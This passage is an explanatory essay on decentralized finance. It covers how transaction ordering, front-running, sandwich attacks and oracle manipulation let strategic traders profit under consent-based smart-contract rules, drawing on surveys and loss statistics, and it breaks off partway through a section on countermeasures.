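# How Strategic Agents Exploit Permissionless, Consent-Based Protocols: Evidence from Decentralized Finance

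## Permissionless protocols and what their users consent to

Decentralized finance (DeFi) is a set of financial services, such as exchanges, loans and derivatives, that run as programs on public blockchains instead of through banks and brokers. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers keep together under shared rules, so no single company controls it. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, let strangers pay each other using such a record. Ethereum, launched in 2015, also let them store programs in the record, and much of DeFi was built on it. *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on DeFi, reports that the value held in DeFi programs peaked at more than $253 billion on 2 December 2021, with 57 percent of it on Ethereum.

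Such a service is a permissionless protocol, which is a set of rules run by software that anyone can use without approval or identification. It is also, at least in principle, a consent-based protocol, in which assets leave a participant's account only under rules that the participant chose to accept. Anyone can read the rules beforehand and decline to use the protocol. Participants have nonetheless lost large sums to other people who did only what the code allowed. Some profited from the order in which transactions ran. Others combined contracts in ways that nobody had planned for, or supplied them with false price information. Such conduct is usually called an "exploit", which here means a use of a protocol that its designers did not intend and that is profitable at others' expense, whether or not it is lawful.

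### From signature to final record

Suppose a trader wants to buy ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, with USDC, a token that its issuer redeems for one US dollar. Her wallet software drafts a transaction that specifies the program to use, the amount to pay and the processing fee she offers. She signs it with her private key, a secret number used to prove that the order came from her account, and the wallet sends it to one of the network's computers. That computer checks the signature and whether her account can cover both the payment and the fee, according to Cyfrin's *The lifecycle of a transaction*. If the transaction passes, it enters the mempool, the public waiting area where anyone can see submitted transactions before they run, and copies spread across the network.

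Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator, a computer operator who has deposited at least 32 ETH, to propose the next block of transactions. The validator chooses which waiting transactions to include and in what order. Arriving early does not guarantee a transaction a place near the front, so senders compete by offering higher fees. The network's computers then run the block's transactions one after another, each starting from the balances left by the previous one, and the other validators vote on the block.

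Inevitable-eth, an explanatory site about Ethereum, estimates that the block becomes permanent, or reaches finality, after about 13 minutes of voting. After that, according to the guide *Block Confirmations*, nobody can reverse the block unless validators forfeit a third of all the ETH they have deposited. This applies even to payments that the sender regrets.

The order of transactions changes what people receive, so it matters that transactions wait in public view and that the validator can arrange the block freely. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order.

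### Programs that trade, lend and look up prices

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to its code. A user's transaction runs the contract, which can call other contracts. The transaction is atomic, meaning that either all of its steps take effect or none do. If someone buys a token on one exchange and sells it on another in the same transaction, the purchase is undone if the sale fails. Atomicity also makes flash loans possible, which are uncollateralized loans that the borrower takes and repays within a single transaction.

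The trader who wants ETH will probably deal with an automated market maker, a contract that trades two assets from a pool at a price set by a formula. Other users supply the pool and earn fees from it. The simplest formula is the constant-product rule,

x · y = k

where x is the amount of one asset in the pool, y is the amount of the other, and k is a number that a trade must leave unchanged. Take a pool with 200,000 USDC (x) and 100 ETH (y), and ignore fees. Then k is 20,000,000. If the trader pays in an amount Δx of USDC, the contract pays out whatever amount Δy of ETH keeps the product constant:

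(x + Δx)(y − Δy) = k, and therefore Δy = y · Δx / (x + Δx)

For 10,000 USDC, the trader receives 100 × 10,000 / 210,000, or about 4.76 ETH. She pays an average of 2,100 USDC per ETH, compared with the 2,000 implied by the pool's starting ratio, and her trade raises the implied price to about 2,205. The bigger a trade is relative to the pool, the worse its price. If ETH still sells for 2,000 elsewhere, other traders can profit by selling ETH into the pool until the gap closes, so the pool's price follows the wider market without anyone setting it.

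Now suppose a stranger's identical order runs just before hers. The pool then holds 210,000 USDC and 95.24 ETH when her trade starts, so the same 10,000 USDC buys her only 4.33 ETH. She can't know when she signs whether this will happen, so she can attach a slippage limit, the worst price she will accept. If she sets the minimum at 4.70 ETH, the trade fails and she keeps her USDC, though she still pays the processing fee. If she sets it at 4.30 ETH, the trade goes through. A tighter limit protects her from a worse price but makes the trade more likely to fail when the market moves.

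DeFi lenders may not know who their borrowers are, so loans have to work without credit checks or debt collectors. Lending contracts therefore require collateral worth more than the loan. Borrowing this way lets someone use one token for a while without selling another. Ethereum's documentation, in *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, gives the example of a protocol with a 30 percent limit, where a $100 deposit supports a loan of up to $30. If the collateral's value falls to $90, a $30 loan exceeds the limit. Typically anyone may then liquidate the position by using the collateral to repay the lenders. The borrower pays a penalty, and lenders depend on strangers competing to liquidate the position for a share of it.

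To detect that the collateral has fallen to $90, the contract needs the dollar price of ETH, which it cannot compute from its own code. An oracle is a mechanism that supplies a contract with a fact it cannot compute. Some oracles copy prices from conventional exchanges outside the blockchain. Others use the ratio of assets in an automated market maker's pool, which is convenient because the data is already on the same blockchain. This is risky because a single trade can move the pool's price. In the worked example, one purchase of 10,000 USDC moved it by ten percent.

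Contracts can be combined like this because any contract can call any other without permission, a property called composability. Zhou and colleagues give the example of investment protocols that place their users' deposits in other teams' exchanges and lending platforms. A depositor in one of these investment protocols relies on several sets of rules, even if she hasn't heard of them all.

### The case for voluntary exchange under enforced rules

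The idea that software could host markets among strangers is older than blockchains. Mark S. Miller, then at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and K. Eric Drexler, then at MIT, set it out in three papers in 1988. They observed that computer scientists struggle to coordinate action in complex systems, a problem that societies have faced for millennia and have tested many competing solutions to. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) considered trade and prices among the most successful of these solutions because they combine many parties' local decisions into behavior that works for the whole. They proposed that programs should trade computing resources with one another. A companion paper presented auction methods for processor time and storage. Agoric, a software company named after this work, describes the papers as a plan for software agents that create markets and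 take part in them.

ULS Workshop Wiki's *AgoricComputation* quotes a definition of an agoric system as software that runs on market mechanisms and is built from self-contained programs, which can withhold or exchange information, access and resources. The term comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting and market place. Encapsulation, the ability to withhold these things, makes the exchange voluntary because one program cannot take what another holds. It can only send a request, which the other program's code grants or refuses. In ordinary markets, property law and the courts protect what people hold.

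Miller later returned to the theme in *Gaming the Future: Technologies for Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation*, written with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. Duettmann (2024) is a simplified version. The book's concern is that powerful technologies will spread, bringing new dangers and authoritarian attempts to control them. It proposes making cooperation easier and safer without putting anyone in charge. The Foresight Institute, the nonprofit behind the book, says that commerce secured by cryptography allows "decentralized, secure cooperation across humans – and AIs". It calls the result "Paretotropian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody a Pareto improvement.

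People enter an exchange only if they expect to gain by their own standards. If software enforces the terms, neither side has to rely on the other's honesty, so neither needs to know who the other is or what it wants. This is especially attractive when one party is an AI system whose motives nobody can check. A bank would be taking an unusual risk by lending to an anonymous program, but a contract that already holds the collateral can lend to it on the same terms as any other borrower.

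### What "voluntary" covers

This argument depends on what a participant has agreed to. A DeFi user might consent to a single transaction, to the published rules, or to the outcome. In a simple trade, these are nearly the same. The buyer in the example signed one order under a formula she could have looked up, and her slippage limit set the minimum she would accept. If she asks for at least 4.70 ETH and receives 4.70, it is hard to say that anything happened without her agreement, although she might reasonably object if somebody had arranged the block so that she got only the minimum.

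People who supply the pool, by contrast, sign only one transaction, the deposit. For months afterwards, other people's transactions change the deposit's value without the supplier's signature. The same is true for someone who deposits money in a lending contract. These users have agreed to the rules and bear whatever gains or losses result. When they lose money to an exploit, the exploiter can argue that everyone accepted the code, a defense known as "code is law". The users can reply that accepting the code did not mean accepting this loss.

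Even users' agreement to the rules is often poorly informed. Zhou and colleagues note that users may not inspect a contract before entrusting assets to it, or may be unable to, and may rely on marketing instead. Developers can also keep the readable source code private, leaving only the bytecode public, a machine-level version that few people can follow.

A more stubborn difficulty would remain if every user were an expert. Zhou and colleagues describe a blockchain with a function T, which takes the present state of all balances and contracts, S, together with a transaction, tx, and returns a new state. A block of transactions applies T again and again:

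S(next) = T( … T( T( S, tx₀ ), tx₁ ) …, txₙ )

A reader of the published code can work out T for any given state and transaction. To know what will happen to her deposit, she would also need to know the future states and transactions, in order, and those depend on what other people decide to do. She cannot test every possibility, because even 100 available actions allow ten billion different five-step sequences, before anyone chooses the amounts. Composability makes testing harder still, since the steps may pass through contracts written after she made her deposit.

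Software tools have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues found that, of 29 tools for detecting attacks or weaknesses, 26 dealt with flaws in contract code and 15 dealt with flaws in protocol design. On average, a tool covered only 6 percent of the known types of design flaw. Zhou and colleagues blame composability, which greatly increases the number of paths to examine.

Careful reading of the code does seem to help. In the same survey, about 4 percent of protocols with a security audit (23 of 563) had suffered an attack, compared with about 15 percent of those without one (33 of 213). Zhou and colleagues call this a rough approximation because it rests on 56 incidents. Teams that pay for audits may also be more careful in other ways. An audit can lower the odds of a bad surprise, but it cannot reveal every consequence of a protocol's rules.

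### Which losses put the idea to the test

Many cryptocurrency thefts have little to do with what users consent to. If a thief steals a private key and empties an account, the owner agreed to nothing, and the failure would have been much the same under any set of rules. Plain coding errors are also a separate matter. Every contract runs as written, including a faulty one, so the test is whether the code did what its designers intended. A contract that lets anyone withdraw everything because a programmer forgot a check fails that test. The harder cases for the agoric hope are those in which each contract worked as its designers intended and somebody still found an order of events, a combination of contracts or a false input that caused losses for others. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar line, separating attacks on contract code from attacks on protocols and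 their composition.

Some incidents are hard to classify. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained pools belonging to Balancer, an automated market maker, on nine blockchain networks. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) traces the loss to rounding in the wrong direction and puts it at more than $100 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts it at over $125 million, including losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code, with about $45 million reportedly recovered.

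The developers knew that the rounding was inexact, although sloppy arithmetic is a coding error on most views. According to rekt.news' *Balancer*, a comment in the code described the effect as "expected to be minimal". They had misjudged how an adversary could exploit it, and BlockSec accordingly calls the root cause a price manipulation that the loss of precision made possible. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, say that their firm reviewed earlier versions of the code, before the weakness was introduced, so that review did not catch it. Anyone could read the rounding rule and the comment, but the outcome still came as a surprise.

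The best source on how common the harder cases were in the early years is the survey by Zhou and colleagues, which covers 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022, with total losses of at least $3.24 billion. Flaws in contract code played a part in 42 percent of the incidents, flaws in protocol design in 40 percent, and failures in supporting services, such as key storage and outside data feeds, in 30 percent. The shares overlap because one incident can have several causes. The most common design flaw, found in 28 incidents (15 percent), was an oracle that attackers could manipulate because it took its price from the blockchain itself. Stolen keys or wallets accounted for 22 incidents (12 percent).

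*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) extends the record with 218 incidents from January 2022 to late March 2026, which caused losses of about $7.76 billion. Beyer assigns each incident one main cause. The three largest causes by losses appear below, followed by the three that come closest to rules working as intended.

| Main cause (Beyer) | Incidents | Losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
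| Private-key compromise | 45 | $1,894 million | 24.4% |
| Phishing and social engineering | 12 | $1,511 million | 19.5% |
| Faulty access control | 30 | $994 million | 12.8% |
| Oracle or price manipulation | 43 | $666 million | 8.6% |
| Flash loans | 5 | $266 million | 3.4% |
| Attacks through a protocol's own voting | 5 | $206 million | 2.7% |

The last three rows account for nearly a quarter of the incidents and about 15 percent of the losses. These shares are approximate. Flash loans often fund price manipulation, so labeling an incident takes some judgment. The eight largest incidents also make up half of all losses, so one more large theft can shift every percentage.

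The security firm CertiK put losses to exploits and phishing for the year to 31 October 2026 at about $9.2 billion, a record, as the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reported in *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026). About $6.3 billion came from a single theft in October from wallets at Binance, a centralized exchange. CertiK's total includes $3.03 billion of October's losses that had been frozen or returned.

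In the second quarter of 2026, a more ordinary part of the year, bugs in smart contracts caused 44 of 67 incidents but only about 11 percent of the $764 million lost, according to Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026). Thieves now take most of the money through compromised keys and other operational failures. DeFi exploit losses were 74 percent below their 2022 peak, even though the first half of 2026 had the highest number of hacks on record, according to figures from the security firm Immunefi that The Block published in *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026).

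Losses from transaction ordering hardly appear in these counts. Zhou and colleagues included cases of profit from ordering only where the incident databases they used had listed them, and they counted only two incidents of front-running, in which someone gets a transaction in ahead of another person's. Ordering is not among the twelve largest causes in Beyer's data either. A trader who receives slightly less ETH than she could have may never notice, and she will seldom report a hack.

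## Profit from the order of transactions

Because pending transactions are public, anyone can run one on a copy of the current balances and work out how it will change prices. Whoever builds the next block can use this to put other transactions before it, after it or in its place. This power is valuable for trades in an automated market maker, because each trade changes the price of the next. It is worth little for plain payments, since it hardly matters which of two customers pays a shop first.

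*The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value*, a survey by Mancino and Sevim (2026), recounts that a trader using the name pmcgoohan warned on Reddit in August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched, that block producers could place their own trades on either side of a user's. Ethereum's first block producers were miners, who won the right to propose a block by spending computing power. Validators replaced them in September 2022. Most validators now get ready-made blocks from specialist builders through a system called MEV-Boost, so a builder usually decides the order of transactions.

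### Before, after and around a trade

Front-running means profiting from a pending transaction by getting another one executed before it. Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021) distinguish two kinds in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*. In destructive front-running, the later transaction fails, for example because the front-runner has already taken the bargain. In tolerating front-running, the front-runner needs the victim's transaction to succeed, and so avoids pushing the price past the victim's slippage limit.

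Back-running means placing a transaction just after another one to profit from the change it makes. In the earlier example of a pool with 200,000 USDC and 100 ETH, a trader's purchase for 10,000 USDC raises the implied price from 2,000 to about 2,205. A back-runner can then sell the pool 4.76 ETH for 10,000 USDC. That much ETH costs 9,524 USDC elsewhere, so the back-runner gains about 476 USDC. The sale also returns the pool to the market price. The trader receives her 4.76 ETH whether or not anyone back-runs her.

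Lending contracts reward only the first person to liquidate a loan whose collateral has fallen too far in value. Liquidators can try to beat each other into the next block, or back-run the oracle update that makes the loan liquidatable. Qin and colleagues examined 31,057 liquidations on the lending platforms Aave, Compound and dYdX. In 74.5 percent of them, the loan could already have been liquidated in the previous block, so the winner got in ahead of any rivals. The rest followed a price change within the same block.

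In a sandwich attack, a trader buys just before the victim's purchase and sells just after it, profiting from the price rise that the victim causes.

### A sandwich in the example pool

Suppose the sandwicher also spends 10,000 USDC. Ignoring fees, the constant-product rule gives these results:

| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 100.00 | |
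| Sandwicher spends 10,000 USDC | 210,000 | 95.24 | 4.76 ETH |
| Trader spends 10,000 USDC | 220,000 | 90.91 | 4.33 ETH |
| Sandwicher sells 4.76 ETH | 209,050 | 95.67 | 10,950 USDC |

The sandwicher gains about 950 USDC. Most of this comes from the trader, who receives 0.43 ETH less than she would have without the sandwich, worth 866 USDC at the outside price. The other 84 USDC comes from whoever next brings the pool's price back to 2,000, who now earns 392 USDC from that back-run instead of 476. The pool's suppliers neither gain nor lose from the sandwich. Real pools charge a fee on each trade, which lowers the sandwicher's profit and pays the suppliers a little extra.

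Whether the sandwich works depends on the trader's slippage limit. It would give her 9.1 percent less ETH than the 4.76 she expected. With a limit of 5 percent, her minimum is 4.52 ETH, so her trade fails and the sandwicher sells back for no gain. With a limit of 10 percent, her minimum is 4.29 ETH and the trade goes through. The tighter limit is only a partial defense, because a smaller sandwich that just fits within it would still gain about 520 USDC. The sandwicher can read the limit in the pending transaction.

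Slippage limits exist so that ordinary price movements don't make a trade fail. The trader's 10 percent limit could be read as an offer to accept any amount down to 4.29 ETH for her money, and she received more than that. But reading it as an allowance for accidental price changes fits that purpose better. A trader who sets a limit wants the best price the pool can give when her turn comes, and has no reason to want somebody to worsen it on purpose.

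However, the protocol records only the number. It cannot distinguish an unlucky price from one that a sandwicher arranged, and both satisfy the terms she signed. Ji and Grimmelmann, whose work Mancino and Sevim summarize, propose that people should be liable when they profit by ordering transactions against a user's intent. Most sandwich attacks would lead to liability under that test, but applying it requires a judge who can ask what the user intended.

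### The most a block can yield

MEV also has a formal definition, which Mancino and Sevim give for a single blockchain:

MEV(s₀, A) = max { profit(s₀, σ) : σ ∈ Σ(A) }

Here s₀ is the state of all balances and contracts before the block, and A is the set of available transactions, including any the producer could add. Σ(A) contains every ordering of every subset of A, and profit(s₀, σ) is the producer's gain if the transactions in σ run in that order. MEV is therefore the most the producer can gain from any block the rules permit.

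In the example, let A contain the trader's purchase, a purchase by the producer for 10,000 USDC, and the resale of the ETH that the producer bought. The producer gains nothing by buying and reselling before the trader's purchase, by doing both after it, or by leaving her purchase out. Only a sandwich, with the producer buying before her and reselling after her, yields a profit, so the maximum is 950 USDC. If the producer may also bring in ETH from outside, a sandwich followed by a back-run yields 950 + 392 = 1,342 USDC. This equals the difference between what the trader paid and what her 4.33 ETH would have cost at 2,000 USDC each.

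The answer thus depends on which extra transactions one thinks to include, and nobody can list them all for a real block. Researchers therefore distinguish potential MEV, the theoretical maximum, from realized MEV, the profit actually taken. The two can differ considerably even for a simple strategy. An earlier study estimated that sandwiches on the first version of Uniswap, an automated market maker, could have earned 98 ETH over a stretch of a million blocks. Qin and colleagues found that sandwichers took 62 ETH over the same blocks.

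### How bots bid for position

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues introduced the idea of MEV in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), where they called it "miner extractable value". They also made the first substantial measurement of it.

Daian and colleagues wanted to study how trading bots competed, but the network discards losing bids, so the blockchain has no record of them. They therefore modified Ethereum's client software to record pending transactions and ran it on six computers around the world. Over nine months they collected more than 708 million observations of suspected bots. They focused on what they called pure revenue opportunities, in which a bot makes several trades in one atomic transaction and ends with more of every asset traded. Such a trade cannot lose money except on fees, which makes it easy to recognize. The bots had earned at least $6 million from these trades. The true total was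 higher because the study covered only some exchanges and left out every strategy that carried risk.

One contest, on 15 November 2018, began with an apparent typing error. A user of the exchange TokenStore had offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate. Anyone who bought the token from another seller and sold it to this user would make 0.79 ETH, then worth about $267, and two bots tried. Each repeatedly replaced its own pending transaction with a copy that offered a higher fee per unit of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation. Together they made 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The winning bid came after about five seconds, at more than five times the opening fee rate, and cost its owner roughly $5. The losing transaction also entered the block, where it failed, but its owner still paid a fee. Both bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, too late to affect the result.

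Daian and colleagues named these contests priority gas auctions and modeled them as a game between two bidders for a prize worth 1. The auction ends when the next block arrives, which takes a random amount of time, about 15 seconds on average. Each bidder sees the other's bids after a short delay and must pause briefly between bids. Each new bid must exceed the bidder's own last bid by a minimum step, which was 12.5 percent in the most common client software. The loser pays part of their final bid.

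If each side could make only one secret bid, competition would drive both bids to just under 1 and leave almost no profit. Open bidding with a random end lets bidders start low and raise their bids slowly. A fast bidder can do well by waiting for the rival's bid and slightly exceeding it. But when news of a bid takes longer to arrive than the pause between bids, reactions come too late, and raising on a fixed schedule regardless of the rival's bids can be better.

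Daian and colleagues' main result is that cooperation between two bidders can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by abandoning it alone. The bidders take turns, each raising by the minimum. If either bids early or raises by more, the other immediately raises its bid to the full value of the prize, which leaves no profit. The equilibrium holds under conditions they measured on Ethereum, with 0.4 seconds between turns and a delay of 0.1 seconds. With raises of 12.5 percent, the bids take 17 rounds to reach the value of the prize, and at every turn before the last few, a bidder earns more by waiting than by bidding early.

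Over time the bots' typical raises settled at 12.5 or 15 percent, as the model predicts. Across 138,948 pure revenue trades, many of them uncontested, the median winner kept 65 percent of the revenue. Daian and colleagues suspect uncoordinated cooperation at the miners' expense, although they point out that perfect cooperation would need no public bidding. An operator would also choose the minimum raise simply to save money, so the pattern is weaker evidence of cooperation than its fit with the model suggests.

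According to Ethereum's documentation, these bidding wars also congested the network and raised fees for ordinary users. Daian and colleagues found public messages from people who said that a bot had profited from their mistyped orders, though the researchers could not verify these claims. One person claimed to be a single parent and asked for mercy. These people had signed valid orders, and the bots had only accepted them.

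The research may have attracted more bots. In August 2017, members of the same group published an early warning after testing a bot that captured 58 percent of the opportunities it tried. Most of the bots that became the top earners appeared soon afterwards.

### A reason to rewrite history

More alarmingly, *Flash Boys 2.0* describes how MEV can undermine the blockchain itself. Users can rely on the blockchain's record only as long as block producers prefer adding new blocks to replacing old ones. They normally do, because they earn a reward for each new block. But if an existing block contains far more MEV than that reward, a rival producer has a reason to replace it and take the profit.

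Daian and colleagues describe two attacks in which a miner profits by replacing existing blocks. In an undercutting attack, the miner replaces a recent block that has high fees but leaves some of those fees unclaimed, so that other miners have a reason to build on the new version. In a time-bandit attack, the miner goes back further and rewrites past trades, knowing how prices later moved. If a token rose from $1 to $3 within a day and people traded $1 million of it at the old price, a miner who rewrote that day could become the buyer in every one of those trades and gain $2 million. According to a public estimate from March 2019, renting enough computing power to rewrite 24 hours of Ethereum would have cost $1.78 million, leaving a profit of about $220,000.

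The sums were sometimes large enough to tempt a miner to replace a block. An error in an exchange's pricing formula allowed one trade in their data to bring in 101.6 ETH, when the reward for the block containing it was 3 ETH. Using an existing model of miners' incentives, Qin and colleagues calculate that a rational miner with 10 percent of the network's computing power would try to replace a block once the MEV in it exceeded four times the reward. The largest single opportunity they found was worth $4.1 million, or 617 times the reward. With a similar model, Piet, Fairoze and Weaver (2022), in *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines* identified four blocks in 12 days that would have justified an attack by a large miner.

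These calculations describe incentives, not actual attacks. Miners earned their income in ETH and had expensive equipment to protect, so a visible attack could have cost them more than they gained from it. Daian and colleagues saw no sign that bots were colluding with particular miners, and wondered whether fear of such losses was the reason.

The switch to validators has also weakened the argument, because reversing a finalized block is now so expensive that rewriting a whole day of blocks is no longer a realistic business. Ethereum's documentation still warns that unusually high MEV could tempt validators to replace very recent blocks. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,297 blocks that the network displaced between January 2024 and June 2026, usually because they had arrived late. The displaced blocks revealed transactions that their senders had kept out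 of the mempool, and sandwichers then attacked 2,875 of those transactions. The study could not determine whether anyone had displaced a block in order to attack its transactions.

### How much people have extracted

Qin and colleagues made the first broad measurement, covering Ethereum from December 2018 to early August 2021. They identified sandwiches and arbitrages by looking for patterns in the public record. A sandwich was a purchase, a victim's purchase and a sale, in that order and within one block. The two outer trades had to share a sender or a contract, and the amounts bought and sold had to match to within 10 percent. An arbitrage was a chain of trades in one transaction that ended in the asset it started from. They read liquidations directly from the lending platforms' logs. They counted transactions with a fee rate of zero as private, because the ordinary network does not pass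 these along, so a miner must have received them directly.

| Activity | Cases | Profit | Share of cases sent privately | Profit from private cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage | 1,151,448 | $277.0 million | 9.6% | $82.8 million |
| Sandwiches | 750,529 | $174.3 million | 32.0% | $81.0 million |
| Liquidations | 31,057 | $89.2 million | 6.3% | $10.7 million |

The total is $540.5 million, shared among 11,289 addresses, and nearly a third of it came from private transactions. Qin and colleagues call their figures estimates because they had no confirmed list of attacks to check them against. Three unrelated trades can match their rules for a sandwich attack by chance, and the rules don't detect a sandwich spread over two blocks. Chi and colleagues, cited by Mancino and Sevim, used revised methods and estimated that about $675 million was extracted before the switch to validators.

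Qin and colleagues also tested how much a bot could have earned by copying other people's profitable transactions and running the copies first, without knowing what the transactions were for. They found 188,365 transactions that the bot could have copied profitably, earning about $35 million in total. Anyone who finds an opportunity and submits a transaction through the mempool to exploit it may therefore lose the profit to a copier.

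Piet and colleagues found more than $6 million of MEV on Ethereum over 12 days. Private transactions accounted for 87.6 percent of the extraction, and miners received two thirds of the profit. Searchers, the people who hunt for MEV, have to outbid each other for position. Ethereum's documentation says that in competitive arbitrage they may pay 90 percent or more of their revenue in fees, which go to whoever controls the block.

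No recent study totals the profit from transaction ordering, so its current scale has to be judged from separate measurements. The largest recent figure for Ethereum in Mancino and Sevim's survey is $233.8 million, which 19 major searchers extracted between August 2023 and March 2025 by trading on price differences between centralized exchanges and the blockchain. Arbitrage between blockchains is smaller. A study of nine blockchains found 242,535 such trades in the year to August 2024, with a net profit of $8.65 million.

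The best source on sandwiches is Heimbach and colleagues, who cover July 2023 to June 2026. They count 1.79 million sandwiches on Ethereum that targeted transactions waiting in the public mempool. The median profit was about $10, and a single bot carried out 55 percent of the sandwiches. The daily number has dropped sharply since late 2024. Fewer targets are visible, since the share of trades passing through the public mempool fell from 60 percent to below 20 percent over the three years.

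The count of 1.79 million depends heavily on the cutoff Heimbach and colleagues use to identify sandwich bots. To exclude ordinary traders who happen to buy and sell around others, they include only bots for which sandwiches make up at least a quarter of trades. Raising the cutoff to a third would exclude the largest bot and reduce the count to 0.76 million. The decline in sandwiching is more reliable than the exact count.

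Sandwiching has grown on Solana, a faster blockchain with no network-wide mempool. Keeping trades out of public view there has evidently not been enough to protect them. Heimbach and colleagues found 28 million sandwiches on Solana over the same three years, or 24.3 million under the stricter threshold. The 28 million earned $345 million after fees, about $12 each, and sandwiches continued at roughly 20,000 a day in the last months of the study.

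### Useful and harmful extraction

People who defend MEV first point to arbitrage and liquidation. Automated market makers rely on profit-seeking third parties to keep prices current, and lending contracts rely on them to liquidate loans before the debt exceeds the value of the collateral.

Lehar and Parlour (2023), in *Battle of the Bots*, a preliminary paper, build an economic model on this distinction. Searchers spend effort looking for profitable trades, some of which also benefit society. Screeners spend effort spotting the trades that searchers find and taking them. If a trade is worth R and a screener takes it with probability e, its discoverer can expect only R(1 − e) and will search less. Since screeners find nothing new, society would be best off if they made no effort. In this model, front-running also harms people who never see it, because some wrong prices go uncorrected and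 some bad loans stay open.

Lehar and Parlour then sort real bots into good ones, which arbitrage and liquidate, and bad ones, which front-run traders. After March 2021, bots paid miners an average of more than $1 million a day through private transactions, and good bots paid 77 percent of it. This share suggests that most of the bots' business was useful, but it is a poor measure of how much benefit they provided. Bots pay more when more of them compete for the same trade, and the extra bots do nothing more to correct a wrong price.

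Useful extraction also has drawbacks. If the price of ETH rises to 2,205 USDC elsewhere, an arbitrageur can pay the example pool 10,000 USDC for 4.76 ETH worth 10,500. The pool's suppliers lose the 500 USDC difference. They accepted such losses when they deposited, and trading fees are supposed to compensate them. Still, much of the $233.8 million from arbitrage with centralized exchanges probably came from suppliers like these. Bots that search by trial and error also use up shared capacity. In early 2025, according to research that Mancino and Sevim cite, such bots used more than half of the computation on Base and Optimism, two networks built on top of Ethereum, while paying less than a quarter of the fees. Most of them were looking for arbitrage.

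Even so, arbitrageurs and liquidators provide some benefit in return for their profit, but it is hard to identify one that sandwichers provide. In the worked example, the trader's purchase alone would have left the pool's price at 2,205. After the sandwich, the price is 2,185, still far from the market price of 2,000, and someone else has to correct it. Ethereum's documentation, which defends other kinds of MEV, says that sandwiches leave users unequivocally worse off.

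Victims of sandwich attacks can lose considerably more than the attackers gain. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) examines 2,932 sandwiches on Ethereum from November and December 2024, all against people who had sent their trades privately. Attackers sandwiched one address 28 times. The victims lost about $409,000, or $131 per transaction, while the attackers gained about $294,000. Fees probably account for much of the difference. The sample is small and covers an unusual kind of attack.

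Every victim of a sandwich chose her own limit and received at least her minimum, which distinguishes sandwiching from theft with a stolen key. This is the sandwicher's best remaining defense, but the victim needed some tolerance for her trade to go through in a moving market, and the sandwicher used that tolerance to make her pay more for the same ETH. An arbitrageur who back-runs her leaves her trade unchanged.

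This distinction is easy to draw in a worked example but harder to enforce in a protocol. Validators and builders earn money from both kinds of searcher, and both kinds depend on the same power to order transactions. The pool's contract processes a sandwich as two purchases followed by a sale, each valid under the formula.

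## Attempts to repair transaction ordering, and the 2023 MEV-Boost exploit

A sandwich attacker needs to see a trade before it runs and control which transactions run just before and after it. The repairs now in use on Ethereum mostly give these powers to someone who is trusted not to abuse them. More ambitious proposals would hide the details of trades from everyone until it is too late to exploit them, or make the order of trades matter less.

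### Private submission

A trader can hide her transaction from bots that watch the mempool by sending it straight to a builder, or to a service that forwards it to builders. But she then has to trust the service and every builder that receives the transaction not to trade on it or leak it. If someone sandwiches her anyway, the blockchain records the attack but doesn't identify who leaked her transaction.

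In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Davide Mancino and Davide Rezzoli found that the share of Ethereum transactions submitted privately rose from 31.8 percent in November 2024 to 50.1 percent in February 2025. They also followed 36,205 addresses after each was first sandwiched in the public mempool. Within 60 days, 37.2 percent had used a private channel for the first time, and the rate rose to more than 54 percent among addresses sandwiched seven times. The size of the loss made almost no difference to who switched. Some of these traders would probably have switched anyway, because private submission was becoming more common, and the study has no comparison group of traders who were not attacked.

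Mancino and Rezzoli's counts suggest that private channels usually work. In November and December 2024, the confirmed sandwich victims were about 3.4 percent of public trades but only 0.04 percent of private ones. If one includes every trade that their data source labeled a victim, the shares are 3.8 and 0.2 percent. Mancino and Rezzoli still doubt that private channels offer genuine protection, because they confirmed 2,932 sandwiches against private trades. The comparison does overstate the protection, since many private trades come from professionals who would be hard to sandwich anyway, but the difference is large.

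When private channels fail to prevent sandwiches, the failures seem to come from a few sources. One bot carried out nearly 65 percent of the confirmed sandwiches against private transactions, which Mancino and Rezzoli take as a sign of possible collusion or a compromised channel. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) lists earlier cases, from the last weeks before validators replaced miners.

Most layer-2 networks, which process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum, have a single operator, the sequencer, who receives every transaction privately and decides the order. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found no evidence of sustained or economically meaningful sandwiching on any of the layer-2 networks it examined. Solana also lacks a public mempool but has had millions of sandwiches, probably because its validators take turns receiving transactions, so secrecy depends on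 many operators instead of one. Layer-2 users get better protection, but they have to trust a single company completely.

The Ethereum documentation page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* warns that private channels could turn the blockchain into a "pay-to-play" system. The largest groups of validators would have the most privacy to sell, and the income would help them grow further.

### Separating builders from validators

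Finding the most profitable transaction order for a block takes skill and fast hardware. If validators had to do it themselves, large staking pools would earn more than a person running one validator at home, and small operators would have a reason to join the pools. Proposer-builder separation is meant to prevent this by having specialists assemble blocks and bid to have them included, so that a validator of any size can accept the best bid.

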